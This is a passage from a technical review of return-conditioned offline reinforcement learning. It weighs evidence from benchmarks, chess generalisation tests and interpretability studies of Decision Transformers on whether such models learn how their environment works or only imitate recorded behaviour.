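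Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the Decision Transformer stays steady when given an impossible target return because its output depends little on that target, rather than because it detects that the target is impossible. Its attention layers set how much each token contributes to the output, and they can give the return token almost no weight and still predict the recorded actions well. RvS has no attention layers and always mixes the return with the state.

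To test this, the researchers combined each state and its return into one token, so that attention could no longer use the state while ignoring the return. The altered model's performance depended strongly on its target return and dropped quickly once the target was outside the range in the data. The original model was therefore probably steady because it could ignore the target. That ability is useful in a controller, but it isn't evidence that the model has learned which returns are possible.

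The proposed fix, ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning, has two parts. The first samples high-return trajectories more often during training. The second takes the trajectories with the top 5 percent of returns and adds a random amount to their returns-to-go, so that the total exceeds the dataset's maximum. It then penalises the network if its actions differ from the recorded ones. On HalfCheetah's medium data, RvS scored 16.2 with neither part, 4.0 with only the first and 40.7 with only the second.

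The second part trains the network to imitate the best recorded trajectories when the target is too high. This is close to the nearest-entry rule in the lookup table, except that the network learns it from examples. The higher scores therefore come from more dependable imitation. Capping the target at the recorded maximum is a simpler way to get the same effect, but it did not work equally well everywhere. On Walker2d's medium data, RvS did best with a target of 80 percent of the maximum.

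Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless claim that their method can extrapolate, because in Qbert and Seaquest it scored far above the best return in the dataset. They used the same targets as the 2021 experiments. On a scale where a professional player scores 100, their method scored 19.1 in Qbert, against 17.3 for cloning, and 1.4 in Seaquest, against 2.1. Plain RvS scored −0.4 and 0.2, about the same as random play. Their method clearly prevented a collapse, but it again showed no clear advantage over cloning, which uses no target.

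### Missed targets within the data

A model that can ignore an impossible target return may also ignore a reasonable one. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) tested this with targets that required no extrapolation. For each dataset, they used seven targets spaced evenly between the bottom 5 percent and the top 5 percent of recorded returns. They measured the average distance between requested and achieved return, on a scale where the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100.

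For comparison, a model that ignored its target and always earned a return of 50 would have an average error of 28.6 over the seven targets. The next table shows the reported errors for each kind of data, averaged over four simulated robots.

| Data | Decision Transformer | Return-Aligned Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Medium-expert | 17.3 | 8.9 |
| Medium | 28.5 | 20.0 |

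On the medium data, the Decision Transformer followed its targets no better than the imaginary model that ignores them. Each of these datasets records a single policy, so much of the difference between a good and a bad trajectory probably comes from chance events such as an early stumble. The return may then be only weakly related to the actions, so a network trained to predict actions would gain little from using it. The model did much better on the replay data, which contain many different policies. Its errors there were 7.2 for HalfCheetah and 8.1 for Walker2d, consistent with the close match that *Decision Transformer* had reported for these two robots.

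The results for the four-legged Ant were worse. The model had an error of 23.2 on the replay data and overshot every target. The return-to-go fell in a nearly straight line throughout the episode and ended far below zero, which means the robot kept collecting reward at nearly the same rate after it had earned the requested total. Subtracting each reward from the target should have slowed the robot down, but it had almost no effect.

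On Atari, the average error was about 20 in Breakout and Pong, 42.5 in Seaquest and 184 in Qbert, and it varied widely between runs in Seaquest and Qbert. An error of 184 means that the model's returns were usually far outside the whole range of requested returns. The 2021 finding that requested and achieved returns rise together can still hold, because two quantities can be correlated even when one is consistently much larger than the other.

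Tanaka and colleagues changed the architecture so that the network had to use the return. Their model first processes the states and actions, then applies an additional attention step that draws only on the returns-to-go. After each stage, the model also scales and shifts every state and action vector by amounts it computes from the return at the same time step. Removing this scaling and shifting nearly tripled the error on Ant's replay data.

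The training loss and the data stayed the same, so the objective cannot be the only reason the original model missed its targets. The data contained a usable relation between returns and actions, but the original architecture left part of it unused. Using the return more also helped when the aim was to score as high as possible, raising the score on the medium data for Hopper from 67.6 to 93.7.

The lookup table can still hit a target inside the recorded range, so even a perfect result would show only accurate selection. The seven targets also do not show how the new architecture behaves above that range. A network that cannot ignore its target might collapse there, as the version with joined tokens did.

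### One key in the data, two in the test

Robots that earn reward by moving forward may achieve a higher return just by moving faster. In the two-key task of Ghugare and colleagues, each recorded policy fetches one key, and the model is tested with the return for fetching both. It cannot reach that return by doing what a recorded policy did, only faster or harder.

Suppose each key is worth 1, the log contains a return-to-go of 1 at the start, and the user asks for 2. The nearest-entry table uses the entry for 1, so the agent fetches a key. The target then drops to 1, but every recorded agent that had just picked up its key had a return-to-go of 0. The model therefore receives a pair of state and return that is not in the log twice, at the start and after the first key. After the first key, the table copies whatever the recorded agents did once they had finished, so the agent gets the second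 key only by accident.

A network might succeed by treating the second half of the task as a fresh start. If it ignores the key the agent already holds, a target of 1 is familiar from training, and the agent may fetch the other key. That would be a sensible generalisation, but the training loss doesn't favour it. Knowing that the agent holds a key is useful for predicting the recorded actions, since no recorded agent with one key looked for a second.

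Ghugare and colleagues count this task among those that require more than ordinary generalisation from a training sample. They report that temporal data augmentation improved supervised methods in both their return-conditioned and goal-conditioned tests, and that it lets such methods exceed the returns in the dataset. As with relabelled returns, the improvement came from new training examples, not from requesting a higher return.

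### New levels of familiar games

A target return specifies how much reward to collect, but not what earns it or how the environment works. To handle a new task, a model has to infer both from its other inputs. D4RL's datasets do not test this, because the robot and its environment are the same in training and testing.

In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) tested agents on game levels that differed from those in the training data. They used Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with program-generated levels. Levels of the same game have the same reward but differ in layout and in what an action leads to. The training data covered 200 levels of each game, with another 50 used for tuning and 100 new ones for testing. An agent trained with PPO, a standard online algorithm, produced a million recorded steps.

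The researchers compared six offline methods: plain cloning, a transformer that clones without conditioning on a return, the Decision Transformer, and three methods based on dynamic programming. Plain cloning did best on both training and new levels, but none of the six matched PPO on either.

The cloning transformer is the most informative control for return conditioning, because it lacks the return but handles sequences in the same way as the Decision Transformer. Both transformers came close to plain cloning on the training levels but fell well behind it on new ones, so the return input can't be the main reason the Decision Transformer generalised poorly. A possible explanation is that a history of several frames makes it easier to identify a particular training level and reproduce the moves that solved it, which doesn't help on new levels.

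Expert data may put return conditioning at a disadvantage, since most of the trajectories are good and their returns differ little. Mediratta and colleagues therefore made a second dataset, in which half the data came from an agent half as good as the expert. Plain cloning still did best on new levels, although it imitated the weaker agent along with the stronger one. Performance dropped by a similar amount between training and new levels for all methods, so much of cloning's advantage was already present on the training levels.

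The Procgen results are limited evidence about learned structure, because a low score on a new level may reflect trouble with learning 200 levels at once. The researchers note that methods in such settings usually underfit their training levels rather than overfit them, and that methods that learn those levels better tend to do better on new ones. When they trained and tested on a single level, all the offline methods performed well on most games, and with mixed data those based on dynamic programming equalled or beat cloning. The implementations were therefore evidently sound, and the difficulty came from the variety of levels.

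### New instructions for a shopping agent

The same study also tested agents on WebShop, a simulated online shop with more than a million real products. The agent reads an instruction, such as to buy a blue electric foot grinder for under 50 dollars, then searches, clicks through pages and buys something. The shop works the same way each time, but the instruction determines what earns a reward. The agents learned from 452 human shopping sessions covering 398 instructions, and the test used 500 new instructions.

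On WebShop, cloning again did better than two methods based on dynamic programming, both in average score and in the share of fully successful purchases. But Mediratta and colleagues did not run the Decision Transformer there, because many WebShop pages fill 512 tokens and the model's input had no room for several steps of history. The result is therefore evidence about offline learning in general, but not direct evidence about return-conditioned models.

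A fairer test of unseen tasks would need to specify the new task in the agent's input, as this design does by including the instruction. Without the instruction, a high target return would indicate that the agent should earn a lot, but not whether it should buy a grinder or a shelf.

### New Atari games

A multi-game Decision Transformer from 2022 learned 41 Atari games with a single network. In a typical game, the play in its training data was about as good as a human's, and the network played clearly better than that. The data came from agents at different stages of learning, so a model can beat the average by selecting the better play.

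The main training left out five more games: Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner. The network was then fine-tuned on each game separately, meaning that its training continued on about 500,000 recorded steps from that game. Its score was measured only after fine-tuning, and larger versions of the network did better.

The fine-tuning experiment does not measure zero-shot success, which would mean playing a new game without any training on it. The experiment also used a considerable amount of new data. The original Decision Transformer learned each of its four games from scratch with 500,000 steps, and it reached a professional's level in Pong. So a good score after fine-tuning can come mostly from the new recordings.

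Comparing a pretrained network after fine-tuning with an identical one trained from random weights on the same new data shows whether the earlier games were useful preparation. If the pretrained network does better, the advantage could come from knowledge of how actions lead to rewards, but it could equally come from the ability to find moving objects on a screen, which a network can learn by imitation alone. A further comparison with a network pretrained on the same games without returns would help to separate these explanations.

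### When an action no longer leads to the same place

The same action can have different results in different Procgen levels, but the network sees many such variations during training. A harder case is an environment that changes after the data were recorded. If builders block the passage from the hall to the desk, the delivery log still pairs the hall and a return-to-go of 8 with *go to desk*, although that move can no longer achieve that return.

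A memoryless model with a target of 8 would send the robot into the barrier. If the failed move used 1 unit of energy, the target would rise to 9, and the robot would probably try again, because the direct route fits a target of 9 at least as well as a target of 8. A Decision Transformer would also have a history showing that the robot had tried to leave and was still in the hall. That is enough to detect the change, but no recorded trajectory contains a failed move, so the model was never trained on what to do after one.

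Dynamic programming on the same log would fail too, because it would compute the value of the hall from a move that no longer works. Failure under changed dynamics is therefore weak evidence that a model only imitates. Success would be stronger evidence that it has learned structure, but only if the new situation required the model to abandon an action that its data favour.

Varied training data can help a model handle such changes. When Mediratta and colleagues increased the number of Procgen levels in the training data from 200 to as many as 100,000, all the offline methods improved on new levels. Adding data without adding levels did not help, just as extra data from the same policies had hardly helped in the divided mazes.

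### Chess positions that cannot occur in training

Chess makes it easier to separate knowledge of the rules from the ability to win. Mészáros and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on about half a billion positions, each labelled with the best move chosen by Stockfish, a leading chess program that searches through possible continuations. The model used plain behaviour cloning, without return conditioning. It received only the current board and could output illegal moves.

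Before training, the researchers removed every position that can arise only after a pawn has become another piece, such as a board with three white queens. They then tested the model on those positions and on others even further from ordinary play.

| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 71% |
| Puzzles with excluded combinations of pieces | 99.6% | 68% |
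| More pieces of one type than a side starts with | 97% | 30% |
| Starting positions with a shuffled back row | 96% | 23% |
| Kings, rooks and up to 15 knights | 90% | 2% |

The model mostly made legal moves even on boards that look nothing like its training data, which no simple table of recorded positions could do. Learning how each piece moves evidently helped the network predict the recorded moves, and what it learned also applied to new arrangements. In the puzzles with excluded combinations, its only illegal moves involved pieces that could not move without exposing their own king, and it made that mistake in 4 of the 342 positions where it was possible.

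The shuffled starting positions are weaker evidence of this than they appear. The pawns start on their usual squares, so an ordinary opening pawn move is legal however the pieces behind them are arranged. A model that always played the same one would score 100 percent on legality. The boards with many knights are a better test of the rules, and the model still made a legal move on them nine times out of ten.

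Choosing good moves was harder. On the boards with many knights, the model's move matched Stockfish's 2 percent of the time, the same rate as picking at random from 50 moves. It did far better on the puzzles, but each puzzle has one clearly best move and takes only a few moves to solve. Matching Stockfish is also an imperfect measure at the start of a game, where several moves are about equally good.

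Full games give clearer evidence. The researchers entered the model in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, levels 0 to 4 out of 20. In standard chess it came third of six, ahead of levels 0 to 2. In Chess960, the variant with a shuffled back row, it came fifth, ahead of only level 0. Against people and programs on the website Lichess, its rating was about the same in both variants. The researchers suggest that human players also rely on memorised openings and lose that advantage when the back row is shuffled, whereas Stockfish searches in the same way from any position.

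Another test used Horde, a chess variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing everything. The model made legal moves 96 percent of the time but finished last against versions of Stockfish adapted to the variant. The table of results implies that it won 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. (The text gives 76 wins as Black, which is the total for both colours.) Black's goal was new, and the model had no input that could describe it. Capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess too, so some of the wins as Black may come from a tendency to capture that the model had already learned.

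These results show that a network trained only to imitate can learn something general about its environment. They don't show that a return-conditioned model trained on a million robot steps learns as much, because the chess model had hundreds of times as many examples, each labelled by a program that had already calculated the consequences. They also don't show what role the return plays. To test that, researchers could train a chess model that takes the desired result as an input, then request a draw instead of a win on a board with three queens. The model's move would show whether it could apply that request to a position absent from its training data.

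## What do the model's internals show?

A model that has learned how its environment works can take the same actions throughout the training data as one that has learned a shortcut. For example, one network might send the delivery robot from the hall to the desk because it represents the desk as one move away, while another might do so only because that action appears with "hall" and a high target in the data. They will score equally until a test includes a situation where the two rules lead to different actions. Ghugare and colleagues could identify shortcuts because their worlds were small enough for them to inspect every decision.

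In larger worlds that is impractical, so some researchers study the network's internal computation instead. In probing, they train a simple predictor, usually linear, to recover a fact, such as the position of an obstacle, from the network's internal activity. They can also disable part of the network (ablation) to see how its behaviour changes, or alter an internal value (intervention) to see whether the action changes as it would if the fact had changed. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, while ablation and intervention can show that the network uses it.

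### A one-layer model in a grid world

In *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (2023), Joseph Bloom applied these methods to small Decision Transformers. The agent must reach a green square in the corner of a grid while obstacles move at random. Reaching the square gives a reward of up to 1, which shrinks the longer the agent takes. Hitting a wall or an obstacle gives −1 and ends the episode, and surviving until time runs out gives 0. The training data came from a PPO agent that was still learning, so it includes failures as well as successes.

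Bloom tried networks with up to two layers and nine time steps of history. The network that performed well most reliably had one layer with two attention heads, and its only inputs were the current view, the time step and the return-to-go.

The curve of achieved against requested return was S-shaped. The model was accurate at targets of −1, 0 and nearly 1. Targets between −1 and 0 never occur in the data, so its behaviour there means little. It overshot targets between 0 and 1, earning about 0.8 when asked for 0.3. Bloom attributes this to the data, which contain far more returns near 0.8 than near 0.3. A model that represented how the reward falls with time could have earned 0.3 by waiting before entering the goal.

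The model had learned three behaviours, and the target return switched between them.

| Target return | Avoids walls | Avoids obstacles | Avoids the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | yes | no | yes |
| 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.9 | yes | yes | no |

Walking into a wall would also earn −1, but the model appears not to do so. Imitation would explain this if most of the recorded failures were collisions with obstacles.

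### How the parts contribute to an action

The network gives each action a score. Each component adds its output to a running total, and the scores depend linearly on that total because Bloom had removed the usual normalisation steps. A score can therefore be split into contributions from each component. Only differences between scores affect the choice of action, so Bloom mostly analysed the score for moving forward minus the score for turning right.

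The return and the view enter the network as separate tokens, and the network predicts the action from the view's token, so the return can influence the action only through the attention heads. Attending to the return favours moving forward, and a higher return strengthens this effect. When an object is in the square ahead, one of the heads attends to the view instead. This removes the push forward and adds a push against moving forward, so the agent turns away from obstacles.

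Bloom then disabled one component at a time by replacing its output with its average.

| Disabled component | Target return | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| First attention head | −1 | enters the goal from above |
| Second attention head | 0.9 | walks into obstacles |
| Feed-forward layer | −1 | heads into the goal from the left |

The intact model did none of these things, so the components cause the behaviours. But different components keep the agent out of the goal when it approaches from different directions. This looks more like a collection of rules than a single representation of what entering the goal earns. Bloom describes each rule as a combination of a return, a feature of the view and an action. The rules are more general than a lookup table, because a feature such as "obstacle ahead" covers many views. The network can still follow them without predicting an action's result.

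### When an obstacle resembles a goal

Early versions of the model avoided the goal even when they should have entered it, because of how Bloom had encoded the objects. Each type of object had a number, 6 for an obstacle and 8 for the goal, which the network multiplied by learned weights. An obstacle's input was therefore three quarters of the goal's, so learning to avoid one also taught the network to avoid the other. Bloom fixed this by training more often on the final step of each trajectory.

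The final model's weights show that it works around the encoding by combining the object and colour codes. For the square directly ahead, it adds 0.27 times the object code minus 0.742 times the colour code to the preference for moving forward.

| Square ahead | Object code | Colour code | Contribution to moving forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
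| Goal | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

This part of the network strongly discourages walking into walls and mildly encourages entering the goal. It does almost nothing to discourage moving into obstacles, which explains why disabling the second attention head led to collisions.

The early models' weights suggest a fault in the input format. Their behaviour alone could have been mistaken for a broader failure to learn that the goal was valuable. Bloom later found mostly similar results with a better encoding, so the main findings do not depend on this fault.

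### Matching a key or a ball

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* introduces Bloom's next model, MemoryDT, whose task requires memory. The agent starts beside a key or a ball and walks down a corridor that ends with a key on one side and a ball on the other. It earns a reward for going to the object that matches the first one. MemoryDT has three layers and a history of nine time steps. It learned from 24,000 episodes played by a trained agent. In two thirds of them, the agent's choices were much more random than usual.

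MemoryDT goes to the matching object when given a target return of 0.9 and to the other object when given a target of 0. With a target of 0, its choice of actions is also much less certain, and it gives some probability to pointless actions such as "drop", which the noisier agent often took. The target therefore seems to work partly by indicating which recorded agent to imitate. Bloom also reports that the model had not learned the true relation between the time taken and the return.

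In one of the four possible layouts, the model is uncertain at the end of the corridor when given a target return of 0.9. It turns round, looks at the first object again and then chooses correctly. With a target of 0 in the same layout, it turns towards the wrong object 88 percent of the time. The model evidently has information about which object is wrong, but does not use it fully when the target is high.

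*Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, by Bloom and Jay Bailey, describes a search for this information in the model. The model's input is a sum of learned vectors, one for each object or colour at each position in view. The first object can appear at several positions, depending on where the agent stands and which way it faces, and nothing in the input marks it as the object to match. The vectors for keys at these positions shared a component, and the vectors for balls had the same component with the opposite sign. The network had learned a single direction that represents whether the object to match is a key or a ball.

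To test whether the network uses this direction, they left the first object in place and added two decoys of the other type at positions where the first object can appear. No such view occurs in the training data. The decoys usually shifted the preference between left and right 80 to 90 percent as much as swapping the object did. Changing the direction inside the network had much the same effect, and the decoys also shifted the preference of a second model trained on the same data. The effects of single decoys were less predictable. In one layout, a decoy at one position had 43 percent of the effect of both together, while a decoy at the other had 3 percent.

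This is good evidence that a network trained to predict actions can learn to represent a fact that is not explicit in its input. The target return changes how the network uses that fact. With a high target it mostly chooses the matching object, and with a low target it mostly chooses the other. However, in one layout with the highest target, reversing the direction does not reverse the choice. The fact also describes the current episode, not the consequences of actions.

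### How much weight can toy models bear?

These studies show what a Decision Transformer can learn, but they are weak evidence of what larger ones usually learn. Bloom considers success with such a simple model only weak evidence that the methods will work on more complicated ones, and did not expect behaviours to be as neatly localised in a bigger network.

Bloom also chose the one-layer model's settings to make it easier to interpret, and kept training after the loss had stopped falling to favour general rules over memorised cases. There was some evidence that the model performed well long before it became interpretable, so a network trained only until it scores well may have messier internals.

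We can conclude even less from the absence of planning in these models. In the first task the goal never moves, and in the second there is only one real decision. A network can do well at both without working out where a series of actions leads, so training on either task does little to encourage planning.

### Where the return enters the computation

The Decoupled Decision Transformer, the 2026 variant by Wang and colleagues, provides indirect evidence about models trained on standard benchmarks. It receives only the latest return-to-go, just before the output, where the return scales and shifts the vector from which the network computes the action.

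Wang and colleagues compared this variant with the original model and with a version of the original that can attend only to the latest return. The table shows each model's average D4RL score across three walking robots.

| Data | Decision Transformer | Older returns hidden | Decoupled Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | 62.1 | 62.2 | 69.3 |
| Medium | 61.7 | 62.1 | 73.7 |
| Medium-expert | 101.2 | 101.7 | 104.9 |

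Hiding the older returns changed the overall average by less than half a point, so the original model does not need them. Removing redundant returns therefore cannot explain most of the new model's gain of nearly 8 points. The gain probably comes mainly from how the new model applies the latest return. Almost half of the gain is due to one dataset, Hopper's medium data, where the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4. Tanaka and colleagues had already got a similar improvement on that dataset with an architecture that also scales and shifts vectors according to the return.

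The decoupled model's transformer never receives the target return, so its computation does not depend on it. A single linear layer converts the return into the scale and shift. Replacing this layer with a more complex network lowered the score on Hopper's medium data to 90.3. A model can therefore score well on these tasks even if the return only makes a simple adjustment near the end, which is about what selecting among recorded behaviours would require. This does not show that the original Decision Transformer works the same way, because the decoupled model does so by design.

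Wang and colleagues also compared attention patterns on two of the robots. The original model's attention was scattered over the history, while the new model's was concentrated on recent steps. They suggest that this more efficient use of attention explains the higher scores, but did not test this by intervening on the attention.

On the puzzle game 2048, all three versions scored 0.93. The only reward comes at the end, so the older returns are copies of the latest one and removing them loses no information. Wang and colleagues accept that older returns can help in other cases, for example when past rewards contain information that is missing from the observations.

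### When must an agent contain a model of its environment?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that sufficiently general abilities require a model of the environment. By a model they mean an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The theorem has four conditions:

1. The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and every state is reachable from every other.
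2. The agent observes the full state and follows a deterministic policy for each goal.
3. The goals include sequences of up to n subgoals, and choices between such sequences.
4. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Anyone who can query the policy can then estimate every transition probability with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

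For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.24 when n is 11 and 0.07 when n is 101.

The proof shows how to infer the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a door opens on 70 percent of attempts. A robot turns left or right, then tries the door ten times. It succeeds if it turned left and the door opens at most k times, or if it turned right and the door opens more than k times. An optimal robot chooses the more likely outcome, so it turns right when k is 6 and left when k is 7. The switch at 7 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.7, and more attempts make the estimate more precise.

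The result does not extend to agents that pursue only goals achieved right after their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for such goals gives no information about the transition probabilities.

A return-conditioned model does not meet the theorem's conditions because its input is a number, which cannot specify a sequence of places to visit or a choice between two such sequences. Models that receive a goal come closer, but the ones Ghugare and colleagues tested often failed to reach even a single location if the start and goal had never occurred together. If an agent always fails at an achievable goal, δ is 1 and the bound becomes infinite.

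The re-weighting formula implies that comparing a perfect return-conditioned model with the behaviour policy shows how much each action changes the chance of a given return, but not which state the action leads to.

A network that fails to meet the conditions may still have a model of its environment. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent might have a model and plan badly with it. In their experiments in a random environment with 20 states, every agent failed completely at some goals, but the estimates were still accurate on average when the agent did well on most long goals. The theorem also shows only that a capable agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

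*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half, and to partially observed environments. The theorem can therefore cover a model that samples its actions, but the model must still succeed at many multi-step goals.

### Probing studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent probing studies provide little direct evidence on whether ordinary return-conditioned models represent the consequences of actions. *Toward Explainable Offline RL* (2025) examines Elastic Decision Transformers with an added training signal for intrinsic motivation, which is meant to encourage exploration. It finds that the relationship between the geometry of the networks' input vectors and the networks' scores differs across environments. *How Intrinsic Motivation Shapes Learned Representations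 in Decision Transformers* reports that one version of the signal makes these vectors more compact. But vectors can be compact whether or not they contain information about the consequences of actions.

Another approach is to train the model to represent a particular fact. *Belief-Aware Decision Transformers for Offline-to-Online Decision-Making under Partial Observability* describes the ordinary model's representation of hidden state as hard to inspect. Its own model steers a drill underground and has an extra output trained with simulator data to predict hidden physical variables. This makes the representation easier to check, but the information comes from added supervision, not from predicting actions alone.

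An early experiment in *Decision Transformer* used a similar extra output. It modified the model to predict returns as well as actions in a game that involves picking up a key and reaching a door. The model's return predictions changed as the episode unfolded, and its attention was concentrated on the steps where the agent picked up the key or reached the door. The architecture can therefore learn which events matter for the reward when the loss includes predicting returns, but the standard loss doesn't include this.

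Evidence from related models is more encouraging. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) probes a six-layer transformer trained on goal-directed behaviour in a grid world. The data did not label the agent's current subgoal, but linear probes identified it about 50 percent of the time from the middle layers onwards, compared with 30 percent in earlier layers. This supports the finding from MemoryDT that sequence models can represent unstated facts about a task. However, representing the agent's subgoal would also help a model that only imitates the agent.

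For comparison, *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) used linear probes to recover object positions and scores from two networks trained to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. This is less surprising than it would be in a network that predicts only actions, because these networks learn to predict what happens next.

A probe can also recover a quantity that the network has not computed. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) studies transformers that learn a new task from examples in their input. Linear probes accurately recovered the value of each location in a grid, but the researchers suspected that the probes were detecting the grid's spatial layout. They compared probes for the true value with probes for a value based on straight-line distance, which ignores that the agent cannot move diagonally. They concluded that the network had probably learned the layout and not a value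 for each action.

A model may encode accurate information and still make poor decisions. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares four working models that plan by predicting future states in a block-pushing task. Linear probes recovered the state about equally well from all four, explaining 89 or 90 percent of its variance, but the models' success rates ranged from 49 to 93 percent. So even if a probe recovered the office building's layout from a Decision Transformer, researchers would still need an intervention to find out whether the network uses that layout to choose a route.
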